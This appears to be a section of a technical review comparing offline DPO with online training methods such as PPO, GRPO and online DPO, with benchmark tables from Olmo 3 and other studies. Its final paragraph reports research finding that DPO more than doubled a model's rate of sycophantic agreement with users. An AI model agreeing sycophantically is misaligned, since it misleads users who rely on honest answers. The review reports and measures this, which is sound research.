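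Early comparisons mostly favoured online methods. Two 2024 studies, one by Xu, Fu and colleagues and the other by Ivison and colleagues, compared DPO with PPO, an online method. Spangher and colleagues describe PPO's lead in the Ivison study as slight. According to *Humanline* (2025), researchers agreed that online training could reach higher scores but needed more computing and time, and was less stable.

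Li found a bigger gap at 1.5 billion parameters. A version of GRPO that weights each token separately scored 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO, but used about eight times as much compute. The two methods were nearly equal on MATH, at 26.6% and 26.5%, and DPO was slightly ahead at 0.5 billion parameters. Two other versions of GRPO reached only 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K after one pass over the data, so online training does not guarantee good results. Li did not run online training on the larger models.

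These comparisons change both the loss and the source of the answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the model generating the answers received the newest weights. Offline DPO never updated that model, semi-online DPO updated it every few training steps, and online DPO updated it after every step. They trained one set of models on maths problems, scored by an automatic check, and another on chat prompts, scored by a reward model. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy for the first set and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate for the second.

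| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Online DPO did as well as GRPO on maths and better on chat, so most of offline DPO's deficit came from training on outdated answers rather than from its loss. Updating the generator every 100 steps gave 58.9% on MATH-500, as good as updating it every step. This fits the earlier success of training in rounds. Updating less often is also more efficient, because the model can write many answers in parallel between updates. On chat prompts, however, training was unstable at that interval.

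Again, changing the loss made little difference. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from adding an NLL term to online and semi-online DPO on maths, probably because the chosen solutions weren't becoming much less likely without it. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, instead of picking one of each, had no substantial effect either.

The gap may depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) reports that when models were trained to judge which of several programs is correct, GRPO's lead over offline DPO shrank from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. Larger models may need less training on their own new mistakes, but the comparison changes both the loss and the source of the answers, so it can't show which causes the gap.

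### Chat and maths in the same run

Training on fresh answers doesn't by itself prevent reasoning loss. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with online DPO on chat prompts alone, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. They used other runs to test ways to prevent this. Their AlpacaEval scores come from a different judge, GPT-4o, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Online DPO on | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
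|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

When training on maths came first, the later chat stage erased the gain and pushed the maths score below its starting point. Mixing the two kinds of prompt kept nearly all of the maths gain and slightly improved on the chat-only score. Of these experiments, this comes closest to a remedy for reasoning loss after chat training, and it leaves the DPO loss function unchanged. However, it needs problems with checkable answers, and the team tried it on only one model.

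### DPO before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has not replaced DPO everywhere. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning, the same order used for the earlier Tülu 3 models. But the Olmo team note that most recent work on reasoning models skipped preference training, with SmolLM3 as an exception, so their pipeline doesn't show that this use of DPO is common.

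The Olmo 3 team stresses changes to the data. For the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, they used Qwen3-32B to write the chosen answers and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones, following the idea of delta learning. The 200,000 prompts covered chat, maths, code, science and safety. They trained for one pass over the data, and they searched over learning rates and dataset sizes because stopping early proved important.

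The contrast between the answers did the work. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average of ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The team then tested each combination of stages on the same SFT model, with one run for each:

| Stages after SFT | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
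|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The combination had the best average, though it also had the most training. DPO slightly lowered the IFEval score, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model directly for obeying checkable instructions, raised it by more than DPO had lowered it. The two stages therefore seem to add different things, but this should be read with some caution because the gap is only about two points between single runs.

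DPO may help the later stage by giving it more correct answers to reinforce. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every sampled solution fails, because every reward then equals the average. The Olmo team found that DPO increased the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. Xiong's team had found no such increase beyond about 16 attempts. The source of the solutions could explain the difference, since Xiong's pairs came from the model itself, while Olmo's chosen answers came from a stronger model.

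DPO improved Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, in both chat and maths. At 7 billion parameters, its MATH score rose from 65.1% to 79.6% and its AlpacaEval win rate from 21.8% to 43.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised MATH to 87.3%, while AlpacaEval fell to 40.9%. DPO's gains here contrast with the losses in Llama 3, and the wide mix of prompts is one plausible reason.

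Good benchmark scores didn't rule out other side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model agreed with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model made the model more sycophantic than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model, so the pairs that improve reasoning may also increase sycophancy.
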